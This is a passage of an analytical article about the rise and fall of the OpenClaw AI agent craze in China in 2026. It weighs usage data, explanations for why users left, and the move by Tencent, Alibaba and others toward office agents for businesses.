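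Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Xinhua that agents were still too unreliable for long tasks, which kept them out of companies' core operations. Bamboo Works' *AI agents reshaping office ecosystem* adds that agents struggle to work across several business programs, that companies' data is scattered among separate systems and that token costs are hard to control. Agents meant to process an order from start to finish face all of these problems, most of which don't arise in drafting meeting minutes.

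Adoption figures are even less useful as a guide to output because employees who feel social pressure to use an agent will open one whether or not it saves them time. According to CFR, Steinberger told Bloomberg that in many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw". He was probably exaggerating, and state-owned companies were telling some staff not to use it.

The information on jobs is mainly forecasts. Lyu Weifeng of the China Software Industry Association expects routine jobs to come under pressure while employers struggle to find people with skills in several fields. Government guidelines issued in October call for AI to create jobs and for measures against displacement. Neither his forecast nor the guidelines are evidence that agents had already replaced anyone.

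### How OpenClaw lost its users

Semafor reported that by 1 September the United States again had more OpenClaw installations than China, and that a Chinese technology outlet had called OpenClaw a "relic of the past". The change in ranking is weak evidence by itself that Chinese use had fallen, because the scans would have missed owners who kept using the program but had followed official advice to close its connection to the internet or had moved to a company's hosted version.

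But other measures also fell sharply. 字母AI's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026) reports that visits to OpenClaw's GitHub page halved in April from a peak of about 28.8 million and were below 10 million by the end of August. The project gained 5,900 stars a day in February and March, but only about 800 a week in late August, a 98% drop. The rival agent Hermes was then gaining nearly 9,000 a week.

Weekly downloads from npm, the registry that supplies OpenClaw's command-line version, passed 1.5 million in mid-March and then fell back to their level before the craze. The fall somewhat exaggerates the loss of users, because existing users could download each of the frequent updates in the spring, whereas the developers issued no stable release in the nearly seven weeks before version 2.0.

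All these figures are worldwide, as is the Google search data that 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026) used in July to argue that interest was close to zero. Google data is a particularly bad guide to China, where Google's search engine is blocked. WeChat's index of what its users search for and read is more relevant. According to 凤凰网, the index for "lobster" peaked in March and had fallen ever since.

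Semafor attributes the decline to the difficulty of using OpenClaw and the cost of tokens. Both put people off enough that by mid-March there was a market for services to remove OpenClaw. But neither fully explains why users left QClaw, which took a few clicks to install and came with 40 million free tokens a day during its test.

The explanation in 凤凰网 fits QClaw better. Agents handled simple tasks with fixed steps, but a change in a web page or a document's layout could make them fail, and the owner then had to adjust the skill. Many people found that this took longer than doing the work by hand. The repairs are worthwhile for a programmer who runs the same job hundreds of times, but not for someone who tidies a folder once a month.

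A lot of the interest had also been shallow from the start. Thorbecke wrote in the Taipei Times (2026) in early April that much of the hype was "pure fear of missing out", and that people were already earning money by fixing problems caused by OpenClaw, such as recovering accidentally deleted files. People who install a program mainly because everyone else is doing so have little reason to keep it once others lose interest.

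Competition from office agents probably did more to prevent OpenClaw's recovery than to cause its fall. Most of the office agents' growth came after interest in OpenClaw had collapsed in April. By the time OpenClaw 2.0 made installation easy, Chinese users had several alternatives that had been easy to install for months. 字母AI argues that office agents could do 90% of what a general agent did, with clearer prices and less setup, but it offers no test to support the 90% figure. Even Steinberger said in August that he had stopped using OpenClaw. He was spending his days on repairs, security incidents and large amounts of AI-written code from contributors.

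### A fashion, or a way into other products?

The speed of the collapse and the companies' own decisions support the view that the agents were a passing fashion. Tencent is closing the agent it made for ordinary people, and by July its rivals were concentrating on business customers. Cao (2026), in *AI work agents*, reports that Ant Group, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all presented agents for companies at that month's AI conference in Shanghai. Ant's came with 200 ready-made "digital expert" templates, whereas people who "raised lobsters" had set up and trained their agents themselves.

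On the other reading, the craze taught people what an agent was, and they then moved to better ones. The timing fits, since WorkBuddy came out three days after the queue in Shenzhen and became the most visited office agent in China within three months. WorkBuddy also accepts OpenClaw skills, so people who had collected them could keep using them.

But none of the figures track the same people from one product to the other, and what is known about WorkBuddy's users suggests that many came to it another way, as office staff whom Tencent could reach through WeCom and its other work software. Baidu's DuMate gained nearly all its users in September, six months after the craze. Retired people who queued for OpenClaw and gave up on it in April had little reason to want a program for screening job applications.

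The craze is more likely to have led the companies to office agents than to have led users to them. The companies learned from it that the public would let a language model control a computer, and it gave them a reason to try many designs at once. The closure of QClaw on 24 December offers more direct evidence about users, because Tencent will know how many accept its 1,000 credits and move their data to WorkBuddy. Tencent had not published a number by the end of November.
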